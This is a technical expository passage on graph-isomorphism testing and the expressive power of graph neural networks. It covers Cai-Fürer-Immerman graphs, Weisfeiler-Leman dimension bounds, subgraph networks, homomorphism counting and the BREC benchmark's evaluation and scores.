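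The main purpose of the theorem was to answer a question about logic and computation. On graphs with ordered vertices, first-order logic with a "least fixed point" operator, which allows recursive definitions, expresses exactly the properties that a computer can check in polynomial time. Researchers in database theory wanted a language that does the same for unordered graphs, because a query should not depend on how a database stores its records. Without the order, the fixed-point language cannot even express that the number of edges is even. Immerman had proposed adding the ability to count.

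The CFI graphs show that this is not enough. Any one sentence of the extended language uses a fixed number of variables. For graphs of a given size, it can be unrolled into an ordinary counting sentence, which may be very long but uses a number of variables that does not grow with the size. The sentence is therefore true for both graphs or false for both in any CFI pair whose base graph has large enough treewidth. Yet a computer can tell the two graphs apart in linear time, so the language cannot express a property that is easy to compute.

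### How large $k$ must be

The Weisfeiler-Leman dimension of a graph is the smallest $k$ for which $k$-FWL distinguishes it from every graph not isomorphic to it. The 1992 theorem means that the largest dimension among graphs with $n$ vertices grows in proportion to $n$. Later papers have narrowed the bounds on the constant.

*An Upper Bound on the Weisfeiler-Leman Dimension* (Schneider and Schweitzer, 2024) gives the best lower bound, by combining known results on random graphs in which every vertex has degree three. Almost all such graphs with $m$ vertices have treewidth at least $0.04201m$. The compact construction replaces each vertex by four, so the CFI graphs have $n = 4m$ vertices and a dimension of at least about $0.0105n$. These compact CFI graphs have degree six, although the paper states the bound for graphs of degree three, which is the degree of the base graphs. The version that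 replaces each vertex by ten does produce CFI graphs of degree three, but it gives a smaller constant.

| | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Pikhurko, Veith and Verbitsky, 2006 | $0.00465n$ | about $n/2$ |
| Kiefer and Neuen, 2024 | about $n/96 \approx 0.0104n$ | about $n/4$ |
| Schneider and Schweitzer, 2024 | about $0.0105n$ | about $0.15n$ |

The upper bounds use the fact that giving one vertex its own colour lowers the dimension by at most 1. Kiefer and Neuen (2024), in *Bounding the Weisfeiler–Leman Dimension via a Depth Analysis of I/R-Trees*, show that a suitable choice of vertex usually adds at least four vertex colours to the 2-FWL colouring. There can be at most $n$ colours, so about $n/4$ choices are enough. Most of the proof deals with the exceptions. It handles some of these, such as complete graphs, by exchanging edges and non-edges. Others need only a few more choices,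 and their number becomes negligible compared with $n$ as $n$ grows.

These bounds are for the worst graphs of each size, and small or simply structured graphs have a much lower dimension. According to Schneider and Schweitzer, 2-FWL identifies every graph without vertex colours that has fewer than 16 vertices, so it distinguishes every pair of such graphs smaller than the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph. Kiefer and Neuen proved in their 2019 paper that graphs of treewidth at most $k$ have dimension at most $k$, and that some of them have dimension at least roughly $k/2$.

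*Computational complexity of the Weisfeiler-Leman dimension* (Lichter, Raßmann and Schweitzer, 2024) proves that deciding whether a graph's Weisfeiler-Leman dimension is at most $k$ is NP-hard when $k$ is part of the input. The proof uses CFI graphs, whose dimension depends on the treewidth of the base graph, and computing treewidth is NP-hard even for graphs of degree three.

### Why CFI graphs are easy for other algorithms

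A different kind of algorithm detects the twist at once if we know which vertices belong to which group. It picks any one vertex from each group, then counts the base edges for which the vertices picked at the two ends are not adjacent. This count is even in the untwisted graph and odd in the twisted one.

To see why, let $S_v$ be the set that labels the vertex picked at $v$. The vertices picked at the two ends of an edge $e$ are non-adjacent exactly when $e$ lies in only one of their two sets. The number of such edges therefore has the same parity as the sum of the sizes of all the sets $S_v$. This sum is even without a twist and odd with one, whichever vertices we pick. In the hexagon, the groups are the three pairs of opposite corners. Picking three consecutive corners gives one non-adjacent pair, and picking every second corner gives three.

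The same calculation is a small exercise in linear algebra. Let $x_e$ be 1 if a consistent choice of one vertex per group uses the edge $e$ and 0 if it does not. The choice exists if and only if the equations

$$\sum_{e \ni v} x_e = t_v \pmod 2 \quad \text{for every base vertex } v$$

have a solution, where $t_v$ is again 1 only at the twisted vertex. Gaussian elimination, the method for solving linear equations taught in school, answers this in polynomial time. Here it is enough to add up all the equations. Every edge has two ends, so every $x_e$ appears twice and the left-hand sides cancel. In the twisted case this leaves $0 = 1$.

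The tests on tuples cannot carry out this calculation for a fixed $k$ because it involves all groups at once. Each group on its own looks the same with or without the twist, and so does any part of the graph that $k+1$ pebbles can fix. Counting, which lets Spoiler compare the sizes of sets, does not help either, because in the coloured version a pebble on one middle vertex already fixes all the other vertices in its group. An order on the vertices does help, because one can then pick the first vertex of every group. Cai and colleagues show that with an order, first-order logic and a sum modulo 2 are enough for the calculation.

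Cai, Fürer and Immerman also note that their graphs can be canonically labelled in linear time. A canonical labelling numbers the vertices so that isomorphic graphs become identical, which reduces comparing two graphs to comparing two lists. Here the groups can be read from the colours, and the parity shows whether the graph is twisted, so one only has to write down a standard copy of the untwisted or twisted graph.

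Algorithms based on symmetry groups can handle the graphs efficiently even without this special structure. Lichter and colleagues point out that isomorphism is solvable in polynomial time whenever the number of vertices of each colour has a fixed limit. 2-FWL identifies all graphs in which no colour occurs more than three times, but for every fixed $k$, $k$-FWL fails to distinguish some CFI graphs with four vertices per colour. In the early 1980s, Eugene Luks found a polynomial-time method for uncoloured graphs of bounded degree, which also covers CFI graphs built from base graphs of bounded degree.

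The fastest isomorphism algorithms for general graphs combine $k$-FWL with group theory. Babai's quasipolynomial method uses $k$-FWL with $k$ proportional to $\log n$ as one step, and group theory for the symmetries that remain. *Deterministic n^{O(log n)} Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz, 2026) improved the running time to $n^{O(\log n)}$, and to $n^{O(\log d)}$ for graphs of maximum degree $d$.

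Practical graph isomorphism programs mostly use colour refinement or a similar test. When the test can't distinguish any more vertices, they give one vertex a new colour and run it again. In 1992 it was unclear whether CFI graphs would slow down nauty, the leading program of this kind. Neuen and Schweitzer later proved that for every program that works this way using the $k$-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test with fixed $k$, there are graphs on which it takes exponential time.

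## Subgraph networks ranked with CFI pairs

A subgraph network runs ordinary message passing on many slightly altered copies of a graph, which lets it distinguish some graphs that colour refinement cannot. The most common kind uses one copy for each vertex.

1. For every vertex $u$, make a copy of the graph in which $u$ carries an extra mark.
2. Run message passing on each copy separately, with the same weights for all copies.
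3. Combine the final states within each copy into one vector, and then combine the vectors of all copies into the output.

Write $h(u,v)$ for the state of vertex $v$ in the copy where $u$ is marked. One round computes

$$h^{(t+1)}(u,v) = \sigma\Big(h^{(t)}(u,v),\ \sum_{w \in N(v)} h^{(t)}(u,w)\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that the network learns. The output is invariant because every vertex has its own copy and the order of the copies does not affect the result. The network stores $n^2$ states, and a layer takes time proportional to $nm$ on a connected graph with $m$ edges. With 1,000 vertices and 3,000 edges this is about 3 million steps, compared with a billion for the matrix-product network on pairs.

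Marking one vertex is enough to distinguish the two triangles from the hexagon. It doesn't matter which vertex, because all marked copies of the same graph are isomorphic.

| | Two triangles | Hexagon |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 marked, 5 white | 1 marked, 5 white |
| After one round | 1 marked, 2 next to the mark, 3 others | 1 marked, 2 next to the mark, 3 others |
| Neighbours of a vertex next to the mark | the marked vertex and the other vertex next to the mark | the marked vertex and one of the 3 others |

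The colour counts still agree after one round. In the second round, the two vertices next to the mark get different colours in the two graphs, because they are adjacent in the triangle but not in the hexagon.

Some networks delete the vertex $u$ instead of marking it, keep only the part of the graph near $u$, or label every vertex with its distance from $u$. *A Complete Expressiveness Hierarchy for Subgraph GNNs via Subgraph Weisfeiler-Lehman Tests* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) proves that none of these can separate more graphs than marking. As the mark spreads through a copy, each vertex's state comes to encode its distance from $u$, which is enough to reconstruct what the other methods provide. *A Theoretical Comparison of Graph Neural Network Extensions* (Papp and Wattenhofer, 2022) shows that marking is strictly better than deleting when each copy changes up to two vertices. Deleting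 two vertices also loses the information about whether an edge joined them.

### Why one mark is not enough for the rook's graph

A subgraph network with one mark per copy attaches states to pairs of vertices, as 2-FWL does, but uses less information in each update. For a pair $(u,v)$, 2-FWL collects the colours of $(u,x)$ and $(x,v)$ together for every vertex $x$. The colour of $(x,v)$ shows whether $x$ is a neighbour of $v$, so the collection determines the colours of all pairs $(u,x)$ in which $x$ is a neighbour of $v$. The subgraph network adds up only the states of these pairs. By induction, pairs with the same 2-FWL colour have the same state, so the network separates no more graphs than 2-FWL, and thus no more than 3-WL. Frasca and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Extending Subgraph GNNs by Rethinking Their Symmetries*, and a second group proved this bound, which also covers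 designs in which the copies exchange information.

Colour refinement cannot distinguish the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph even after one vertex is marked in each. In both graphs, the marked vertex has six neighbours and nine non-neighbours. Each neighbour is adjacent to the marked vertex, two other neighbours and three non-neighbours. Each non-neighbour is adjacent to two neighbours and four other non-neighbours. The colouring with these three classes is therefore stable, and it is the same in both graphs.

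Marking two vertices in each copy does separate the two graphs. If we mark two adjacent vertices, exactly two other vertices are adjacent to both. These two are adjacent to each other in the rook's graph, where all four lie in one row or column, but not in the Shrikhande graph, which has no four mutually adjacent vertices. Message passing detects the difference in two rounds. This method needs one copy for every pair of vertices, or at least for every edge. *From Relational Pooling to Subgraph GNNs* (2023) describes a two-parameter family of tests that covers most such designs. Each test labels $l$ vertices in every possible way, then runs $k$-WL on each labelled graph.

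### Sharing information between copies

In the basic design, the copies do not interact until the end. Later networks let them exchange information in many ways, and it was often unclear whether an addition increased the expressive power. Zhang and colleagues studied networks whose layers can use any selection of eight basic operations, with two possible orders of pooling. They proved that every such network that passes messages along edges has the same expressive power as one of six tests.

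| Extra input when updating $v$ in the copy of $u$ | Pooling | Power |
|---|---|---|
| None | within each copy first | weakest |
| None | across copies first | stronger than the weakest |
| State of $v$ in its own copy, $h(v,v)$ | within each copy first | stronger than the weakest |
| State of $v$ in its own copy, $h(v,v)$ | across copies first | stronger than all of the above |
| Sum of $h(w,v)$ over all vertices $w$ | either | stronger still |
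| Sum of $h(w,v)$ over the neighbours $w$ of $u$ | either | strongest |

When a network pools across copies first, it combines each vertex's states from all copies before it combines the vertices. The tests in the second and third rows are incomparable, meaning each separates some graphs that the other does not.

A network with more operations per layer does not necessarily rank higher. SUN, a network from 2022 with 12 operations per layer, is exactly as powerful as the earlier ESAN, which has four. RelGN(2), a theoretical design with 39 operations, reaches the top class, but a layer with only three operations does too: the state itself, a sum over the neighbours of $v$ and a sum over the neighbours of $u$. The classes also differ in which simple graph properties they can detect. The basic design with pooling within copies cannot identify cut vertices, whose removal disconnects the graph,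 but it can if $h(v,v)$ is added.

The strongest class of subgraph networks with one mark is still less powerful than 2-FWL. It matches a local version of 2-WL, published in 2020, which replaces an entry of a pair only with one of that entry's neighbours. A local version of 2-FWL collects the colours of $(u,x)$ and $(x,v)$ together, but only for vertices $x$ that are equal or adjacent to $u$ or $v$. It needs the same amount of computation, $nm$ per round, and separates strictly more graphs.

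### One gap worked through

To prove that each gap is strict, Zhang and colleagues choose a base graph for which the stronger test separates the CFI pair and the weaker one does not. They attach a chain of a different length to each group of vertices, so that a test can be used to identify each vertex's group. The pebble game then reduces to a simpler game on the base graph.

Pebble $u$ stands for the marked vertex and pebble $v$ for the vertex whose state the network is updating. The pebbles divide the edges of the base graph into regions. Two edges belong to the same region if a path containing both has no pebble between them. The twist can move freely within a region, but not past a pebble. After each placement, Duplicator names the region that contains the twist. Spoiler wins by confining it to a single edge with $u$ at one end and $v$ at the other. (In general Duplicator may name any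 odd number of regions, but this does not help in the example below.)

In the basic network, pebble $u$ never moves and pebble $v$ moves along edges. To move $v$, Spoiler puts a spare pebble on a neighbouring vertex. Duplicator then names a region while all three pebbles are on the graph. Duplicator may not name the edge between $v$ and the spare pebble, because messages travel only along edges that exist in both graphs. Spoiler then lifts the old pebble, and the spare one becomes $v$. Regions that only the old pebble separated then merge.

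The example shows that the order of pooling matters. Its base graph consists of two diamonds (squares with one diagonal) that share a vertex $c$. The right-hand diamond has vertices $c$, $a$, $b$ and $d$ and edges $ca$, $cb$, $ab$, $ad$ and $bd$, and the left-hand one is its mirror image. The two CFI graphs have 28 vertices each, not counting the chains.

If the network pools across copies first, Spoiler places $v$ before $u$ and wins as follows.

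1. Spoiler puts $v$ on $c$, which separates the two diamonds. Suppose that Duplicator names the right-hand one.
2. Spoiler puts $u$ on $a$. The edge $ca$ now has pebbles at both ends, so Duplicator must name the rest of the diamond.
3. Spoiler moves $v$ from $c$ to $b$. Duplicator may not name $cb$, and naming $ab$ would lose at once, which leaves the region made up of $ad$ and $bd$. Lifting the pebble from $c$ does not enlarge this region, because $a$ and $b$ both have pebbles.
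4. Spoiler moves $v$ from $b$ to $d$. This splits the region into its two edges. Duplicator may not name $bd$, so the twist is on $ad$, between the two pebbles.

If the network pools within each copy first, Spoiler has to place $u$ before $v$. Suppose Spoiler places $u$ on $c$ and Duplicator names the right-hand diamond. Spoiler puts $v$ on $a$ and then moves it to $b$. Duplicator again names the region of $ad$ and $bd$, but when Spoiler lifts the pebble from $a$, this region merges with $ab$ and $ca$. The result is the mirror image of the position before the move, so Spoiler makes no progress. If $u$ starts inside one diamond instead, Duplicator keeps the twist in the other, where $v$ and the spare pebble cannot trap it on their own.

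Spoiler therefore needs $u$ on $a$ or $b$ in the diamond that contains the twist, and can only get it there by placing $u$ after Duplicator has named a diamond. Adding the state $h(v,v)$ without changing the order of pooling does not help on this pair, because it only lets Spoiler move $u$ to the position of $v$, which leads back to the positions already considered.

### Homomorphism counts as a yardstick

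Homomorphism counts describe what a network can compute more directly than games, which mainly show that two designs differ. An architecture determines the count of a pattern $F$ if any two graphs that it cannot distinguish have the same number of homomorphisms from $F$. Zdeněk Dvořák in 2010 and Holger Dell, Martin Grohe and Gaurav Rattan in 2018 described $k$-FWL by the patterns of treewidth at most $k$. For colour refinement, these patterns are the trees.

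For trees, it is easy to see why message passing determines the counts. Let $T$ be a tree with root $r$, let $r_1, \dots, r_s$ be the children of the root, and let $T_i$ be the part of the tree below and including $r_i$. The number of homomorphisms that send $r$ to $v$ is

$$\hom(T, r \mapsto v) = \prod_{i=1}^{s}\ \sum_{w \in N(v)} \hom(T_i, r_i \mapsto w).$$

The network can compute the counts for the smaller trees first, and each further level takes one sum over neighbours.

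Marking extends the method to some patterns with cycles. Suppose that deleting a vertex $x$ from $F$ leaves a forest, a graph without cycles. In the copy for $u$, the network counts the homomorphisms that send $x$ to $u$. Message passing can do this because the rest of $F$ consists of trees. The tree vertices adjacent to $x$ must map to neighbours of $u$, and after one round each vertex's state records whether it is a neighbour of $u$. Summing the results over all copies gives the full count.

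Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2024) proved in *Beyond Weisfeiler-Lehman* that the basic subgraph network can count no other connected patterns, and identified which patterns several other architectures can count. The count for a disconnected pattern is the product of the counts for its components.

| Architecture | Connected patterns whose homomorphisms it can count |
|---|---|
| Message passing | trees |
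| One mark per copy | patterns that become a forest after deleting one vertex |
| $k$ marks per copy | patterns that become a forest after deleting at most $k$ vertices |
| $k$-FWL | patterns of treewidth at most $k$ |

The strongest class of subgraph networks with one mark lies between the second row and 2-FWL. Every connected pattern of treewidth at most 2 can be built from a path by attaching further paths, called ears, at one or both ends. When both ends of an ear lie on an earlier path, they span an interval of it. 2-FWL can count a pattern only if it can be built so that any two intervals on the same path are disjoint or one is inside the other. The strongest subgraph networks can count a pattern only if it can be built without disjoint intervals on the same path.

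If a connected pattern is outside the class of an architecture, the architecture cannot separate the CFI pair built from that pattern. For example, deleting any one vertex from the two diamonds leaves at least one triangle, so the basic network cannot separate their CFI pair, which agrees with the result from the game. Every pattern that one architecture can count and another cannot gives a pair that only the first can separate, so there is no need to search for a special base graph.

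The same classes show why networks with extra marks do not fit between the levels of the $k$-FWL hierarchy. The complete graph on four vertices has treewidth 3, but deleting two vertices leaves a single edge, so two marks are enough to count it. Three triangles joined in a row by single edges have treewidth 2, but destroying all their cycles requires deleting at least three vertices. Networks with two marks and 2-FWL are therefore incomparable, although 3-FWL is stronger than both.

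*The WidthWall* (2026) extends the comparison to hypergraphs, whose edges can join more than two vertices. It replaces treewidth with generalized hypertree width and derives a strict hierarchy of hypergraph networks from that measure.

### Which cycles a network can count

A homomorphism may send several vertices of a pattern to the same vertex, so a homomorphism count is not the number of copies of the pattern in the graph. A six-cycle, for example, has homomorphisms into a single edge. To get the number of copies, we have to subtract the maps that merge vertices. For four-cycles the formula is

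$$\#C_4(G) = \tfrac18\big(\hom(C_4,G) - 2\hom(P_3,G) + \hom(K_2,G)\big),$$

where $P_3$ is the path on three vertices and $K_2$ is a single edge. Both arise from the four-cycle by merging vertices that are not adjacent. In a triangle, the formula gives $(18 - 24 + 6)/8 = 0$, as it should.

The 2024 paper proves that an architecture can count the copies of a pattern if and only if it can count homomorphisms from every graph that arises from the pattern in this way. Errors in different terms cannot cancel. This gives the following limits for cycles.

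| Architecture | Cycles in the whole graph | Cycles through a given vertex |
|---|---|---|
| Message passing | none | none |
| One mark, basic design | up to length 7 | up to length 4 |
| Strongest class with one mark | up to length 7 | up to length 7 |
| 2-FWL | up to length 7 | up to length 7 |

Even 2-FWL cannot count cycles of length 8, because an eight-cycle folds onto the complete graph on four vertices. That graph has six edges and all its vertices have odd degree, so the shortest closed walk along every edge repeats two of them and has length 8. The eight-cycle also folds onto two triangles joined by an edge, which is a second obstacle for the basic subgraph network because deleting one vertex does not destroy both triangles.

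The lower limit for a single vertex has a similar explanation. The basic network computes a vertex's output from the copy in which that vertex is marked, so the pattern must become a forest when we delete that same vertex. A five-cycle through $v$ folds onto a triangle joined to $v$ by one edge, and deleting $v$ leaves the triangle intact. The strongest class avoids this problem with the same amount of computation per layer, up to a constant factor.

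These results show that even the basic design can count the six-cycles in a whole graph, so expressive power does not explain an earlier finding. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues found that ESAN-type networks made larger errors than their own design when counting six-cycles, and suspected that such networks lacked the necessary expressive power.

In a $k$-hop subgraph network, the update for a vertex $v$ can depend on the whole graph spanned by the vertices at most $k$ steps away, including their current states. Chen, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *On the Expressive Power of Subgraph Graph Neural Networks*, prove that for $k = 1$ such networks distinguish all non-isomorphic connected graphs without cycles longer than 3. For larger $k$, the limit on cycle length rises to $2k+1$, under an extra condition on the colouring. The proof matches two vertices of the same colour, one in each graph, and extends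 the matching outwards.

These networks cannot distinguish two cycles of length $2k+2$ from one cycle of length $4k+4$, because the surroundings of every vertex form a path in both graphs. For $k = 2$, the basic network with one mark can separate the two six-cycles from the twelve-cycle if it runs for enough rounds. The positive result also assumes that the update function can tell any two surroundings apart. This is realistic for small molecules, but in a dense graph the surroundings may be almost as large as the whole graph.

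### Pattern counts as input features

If a network cannot count triangles, the simplest remedy is to count them beforehand and add the counts as features. Papp and Wattenhofer study the strongest version of this idea. For every connected pattern graph with at most $k$ vertices, each vertex receives the number of induced copies of the pattern that contain it. An induced copy is a set of vertices with exactly the pattern's edges among them. Ordinary message passing then runs on the graph with these features.

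With $k = 3$, this separates the two triangles from the hexagon, but it separates no graphs that 2-FWL cannot. With $k = 4$, it separates the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph by counting sets of four mutually adjacent vertices. These counts can be computed once in advance, and 2-FWL cannot separate the same two graphs in any number of rounds.

However, no fixed pattern size is enough to replace 2-FWL. Suppose one graph consists of two cycles of length $\ell$ and another of one cycle of length $2\ell$, and each also has a hub, a vertex joined to all the others. If $\ell$ is greater than $k$, a pattern with at most $k$ vertices can contain only arcs of the cycles, possibly together with the hub. Each such pattern occurs equally often in both graphs, and all cycle vertices have the same features. Message passing therefore cannot separate the graphs, however many rounds it runs, whereas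 2-FWL separates them for every $\ell$. For $k \geq 4$, pattern counts and 2-FWL are therefore incomparable.

Papp and Wattenhofer use the same graphs to show a weakness of marking. With two rounds of message passing, a network with $k$ marks per copy fails when $\ell > 2k$, because it would have to place marks all the way round a short cycle. With more rounds, one mark is enough, because its influence spreads round one short cycle and can reach the other only through the hub. The limit on pattern counts remains even with more rounds.

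A still stronger feature is the isomorphism type of the graph spanned by a vertex and its neighbours. Papp and Wattenhofer prove that for every $k$ this feature separates some graphs that $k$-FWL cannot, but that it fails to separate some graphs that 2-FWL can. We can show the first result by adding a hub, a vertex adjacent to all others, to both graphs of a CFI pair. The hub and its neighbours then span the whole graph, so the feature amounts to a full isomorphism test and can take correspondingly long to compute.

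When the patterns are small and the degrees are low, the time needed to count them can be almost proportional to the size of the graph. The number of possible patterns is a greater difficulty. There are 6 connected graphs on four vertices, 21 on five, 112 on six and 853 on seven. In practice, someone has to choose a few that suit the task, such as rings for molecules or cliques for social networks.

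*Empowering GNNs via Edge-Aware Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm* (Liu, Yu and Ji, 2022) builds one pattern, the triangle, into the network itself. It extends GIN with a sum over all edges between two neighbours of a vertex. Each such edge completes a triangle, so the network separates the two triangles from the hexagon. Its power lies strictly between colour refinement and 3-WL. On a graph without triangles the extra sum is empty and the network reduces to GIN, so it cannot separate decalin from bicyclopentyl. A subgraph network with one mark can separate them because it can count the five-membered rings.

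Another method turns the patterns into the vertices of a new graph. For a fixed $r$, each one is a set of $r$ mutually adjacent vertices in the original graph, and edges join two sets according to how many vertices they share. Kunisky and Sawczuk prove that colour refinement on the new graph can separate only graphs that $(r-1)$-FWL separates, and that no lower level of FWL gives a valid bound. With $r = 4$, the new graph has eight vertices for the rook's graph and none for the Shrikhande graph, so this method also separates two graphs that 2-FWL cannot.

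In a deep homomorphism network, every layer can sum over the homomorphisms from chosen patterns, using the current states of the vertices they reach. Message passing is the special case in which the pattern is a single edge. Supplying homomorphism counts as input features corresponds to using larger patterns in the first layer only, which is less expressive. *Expressive Power of Deep Homomorphism Networks over Relational Databases* (2026) proves that deep homomorphism networks can express some properties that no message-passing network with a finite list of homomorphism counts as input can express. This holds even on undirected graphs without features and even if message passing includes a global readout.

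## The BREC benchmark: what trained networks separate

An architecture can separate two graphs if some choice of its weights gives them different outputs. Experiments are needed to show whether training finds such weights, and whether the outputs then differ by more than rounding errors. *An Empirical Study of Realized GNN Expressiveness* (Wang and Zhang, 2024) introduced the BREC benchmark to test this. It consists of 400 pairs of non-isomorphic graphs that colour refinement cannot distinguish. All vertices have the same feature, so a network can use only the structure of the graphs to separate them. A network's realised expressiveness is the set of pairs it separates after training.

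### CSL and SR25

Researchers had previously relied on a few small test sets. CSL (circulant skip links) contains ten different graphs. Each is a ring of 41 vertices with extra edges between vertices a fixed number of steps apart, a number that differs for each graph. Every vertex has degree 4, so colour refinement cannot separate any two of the graphs. The dataset includes 15 renumbered copies of each graph, and the task is to identify which graph a copy comes from. Most of the recent networks that are stronger than colour refinement score close to 100%, so researchers cannot use CSL to rank them.

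SR25 is too hard for most of the same networks. It contains 15 strongly regular graphs with 25 vertices and degree 12, in which adjacent vertices have five common neighbours and non-adjacent vertices have six. 2-FWL cannot separate any two of them. A network with the same limit gives the same output for all 15 graphs, so it classifies only one correctly and scores 6.67%. Some networks reach 100% even though they only partly exceed 2-FWL. Scores on both sets therefore tend to be either very low or 100%, and neither set has more than 15 different graphs. The EXP dataset, also in common use, has only three substantially different pairs of graphs.

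### The 400 pairs

BREC combines graphs from several sources so that different networks fail on different pairs. The last column shows how many pairs the exact 3-WL test separates. This test has the same power as 2-FWL.

| Group | Pairs | Graphs | Separated by 3-WL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60 | non-regular, 10 vertices | 60 |
| Regular: simple | 50 | 6 to 10 vertices | 50 |
| Regular: strongly regular | 50 | 16 to 35 vertices | 0 |
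| Regular: 4-vertex condition | 20 | strongly regular with an extra condition | 0 |
| Regular: distance-regular | 20 | from a public catalogue | 0 |
| Extension | 100 | mostly 10 vertices | 100 |
| CFI | 100 | up to 198 vertices | 60 |

For the basic group, Wang and Zhang ran colour refinement on 11.7 million graphs with ten vertices. Of these, 83,074 (about 0.7%) had the same result as another graph, and Wang and Zhang drew the group's 60 pairs at random from them. The extension group contains pairs on which the methods that Papp and Wattenhofer compared, such as counting small patterns, give different results.

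The 4-vertex condition requires the number of edges among the common neighbours of two vertices to depend only on whether the two are adjacent. In a distance-regular graph, the number of vertices at distance $i$ from $v$ and distance $j$ from $w$ depends only on $i$, $j$ and the distance between $v$ and $w$.

The CFI pairs come from base graphs with three to seven vertices. 3-WL separates 60 of the pairs, 4-WL separates another 20, and neither separates the last 20. Since $k$-FWL separates a CFI pair exactly when its base graph has treewidth at most $k$, the base graphs have treewidth 2 for the first 60 pairs, 3 for the next 20 and at least 4 for the last 20.

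### One network for each pair

Wang and Zhang train a new network for each of the 400 pairs. The network $f$ turns each graph into a vector of 16 numbers, using the same weights for both graphs, and training minimises

$$L = \max\left(0,\ \frac{f(G)\cdot f(H)}{\|f(G)\|\,\|f(H)\|}\right).$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It equals 1 if they point in the same direction, and the loss is 0 when the angle is 90 degrees or more. Training searches for suitable weights and usually takes about 20 epochs. There is no separate set of test graphs.

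In exact arithmetic, an invariant network would give the same output for every renumbered copy of a graph, so any difference between $f(G)$ and $f(H)$ would prove that it separates $G$ and $H$. But computers round, and the rounding error of a sum depends on the order of its terms. The evaluation therefore checks whether the difference between the outputs for the two graphs is large compared with the variation among outputs for copies of the same graph.

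1. Make $q = 32$ randomly renumbered copies of each graph, and compute the differences $d_i = f(G_i) - f(H_i)$.
2. Compute the mean $\bar d$ of these differences and their covariance matrix $S$, which records how much they vary.
3. Compute Hotelling's statistic $T^2 = q\,\bar d^{\,\top} S^{-1} \bar d$.
4. Repeat the calculation with copies of $G$ in place of the copies of $H$.
5. Count the pair as separated if $T^2$ is above 72.34 in step 3 and below 72.34 in step 4.

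If the output were a single number, $T^2$ would be $q$ times the squared mean divided by the variance, which is the square of the ordinary t-statistic. If the differences are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, $T^2$ exceeds 72.34 with probability 5%.

### False positives and false negatives

A 5% error rate would be high for 400 pairs, since a network that could separate none of them would score about 20 by chance. The actual rate appears to be much lower. Wang and Zhang repeat the evaluation with ten random seeds and accept a network's results only if it passes step 4 for every pair and every seed. A network with a 5% chance of failing each check would almost never pass all 4,000.

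The Provably Powerful Graph Network (PPGN), a 2019 network that uses matrix products on vertex pairs, cannot separate graphs that 3-WL cannot separate. The regular group has 90 such pairs, so with an error rate of 5%, PPGN would separate four or five of them by chance. It separated none, so rounding errors evidently don't follow the normal distribution on which the 5% figure is based.

Wang and Zhang also describe a variant with an adaptive threshold, which they did not use for their scores. It makes $2p$ comparisons between copies of the same graph and takes the largest $T^2$ as the threshold. They state a false-positive rate of $1/2^{2p}$, reasoning that the value for the pair exceeds each of the others with probability 1/2. But these events are not independent, since they all involve the same value for the pair. If all $2p+1$ values have the same distribution, the pair's value is the largest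 with probability $1/(2p+1)$. For $p = 5$, this gives a rate of 1 in 11, whereas their formula gives 1 in 1,024.

A fixed cut-off, the usual method before BREC, is much less reliable than the $T^2$ test. With a cut-off of 0.0001 on the distance between average outputs, PPGN appeared to separate 392 pairs, although its theoretical limit is 270. It also wrongly separated 189 graphs from renumbered copies of themselves. The outputs of Graphormer, a transformer for graphs, differ so little that it separated no pairs under this cut-off, compared with 79 under the $T^2$ test.

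False negatives are harder to rule out. Training may miss suitable weights, or the difference between the outputs for the two graphs may be too small compared with the rounding errors. To reduce this risk, Wang and Zhang report the best of the ten runs rather than the average, so a typical run may score lower. They also left out some of the hardest pairs when a network needed too much time or memory. They did not test I²-GNN, which achieved the highest score of any network, on the 20 pairs with the 4-vertex condition or the 40 CFI pairs beyond 3-WL, so it could score on at most 340 pairs.

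Training made little difference for many networks. PPGN separated 212 pairs before training and 233 after, and I²-GNN separated 267 before and 281 after. But a network that uses a local version of 2-WL separated 58 pairs before training and 216 after.

### The scores of 2024

Wang and Zhang tested 16 networks and seven exact procedures, which involve no training. The table gives a selection.

| Method | Basic (60) | Regular (140) | Extension (100) | CFI (100) | Total (400) |
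|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact two-hop neighbourhoods | 60 | 138 | 100 | 0 | 298 |
| I²-GNN | 60 | 100 | 100 | 21 | 281 |
| KP-GNN | 60 | 106 | 98 | 11 | 275 |
| Exact 3-WL test | 60 | 50 | 100 | 60 | 270 |
| GSN | 60 | 99 | 95 | 0 | 254 |
| Exact test with one mark | 60 | 50 | 100 | 41 | 251 |
| SSWL_P | 60 | 50 | 100 | 38 | 248 |
| PPGN | 60 | 50 | 100 | 23 | 233 |
| SUN | 60 | 50 | 100 | 13 | 223 |
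| Local 2-WL network | 60 | 50 | 100 | 6 | 216 |
| Graphormer | 16 | 12 | 41 | 10 | 79 |

The method in the first row labels each vertex with the isomorphism type of the subgraph induced by all vertices at most two steps away. A connected strongly regular graph has diameter 2, so this label describes the whole graph, and computing it amounts to solving the isomorphism problem. This is why the method separates almost every regular pair, but it separates no CFI pairs.

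I²-GNN processes one subgraph for every edge. This lets it separate some strongly regular graphs that 3-WL cannot, as marking two adjacent vertices does. KP-GNN also uses information about the edges among vertices at the same distance from a given vertex. GSN uses counts of small patterns as features.

Outside the CFI group, the networks mostly perform as the theory predicts, and PPGN separates all the pairs that 3-WL does. On the CFI pairs, PPGN separates only 23 of the 60 that 3-WL separates, and some theoretical rankings are reversed. SSWL_P separates 38 CFI pairs, more than PPGN, although it belongs to the strongest class of subgraph networks with one mark, which is strictly weaker than 3-WL. The local 2-WL network should perform about as well as SSWL_P. Exact versions of the two separate 267 and 262 pairs in total, but after training the local 2-WL network separates only six CFI pairs.

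OSAN, which runs message passing on copies of the graph with some edges deleted, has the largest gap between theory and practice. With random deletions it could in theory separate any two non-isomorphic graphs, but it separated only 148 pairs in BREC.

### Graph diameter, layers and rounding

Wang and Zhang attribute the low CFI scores mainly to the size of the graphs. Many networks use only the part of the graph near each vertex, and this part looks the same in both graphs of a CFI pair as long as the twist can move outside it. To test this explanation, they extended the exact neighbourhood method to larger radii.

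| Radius | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs separated | 252 | 298 | 300 | 327 | 326 | 385 | 398 | 398 | 399 | 400 |

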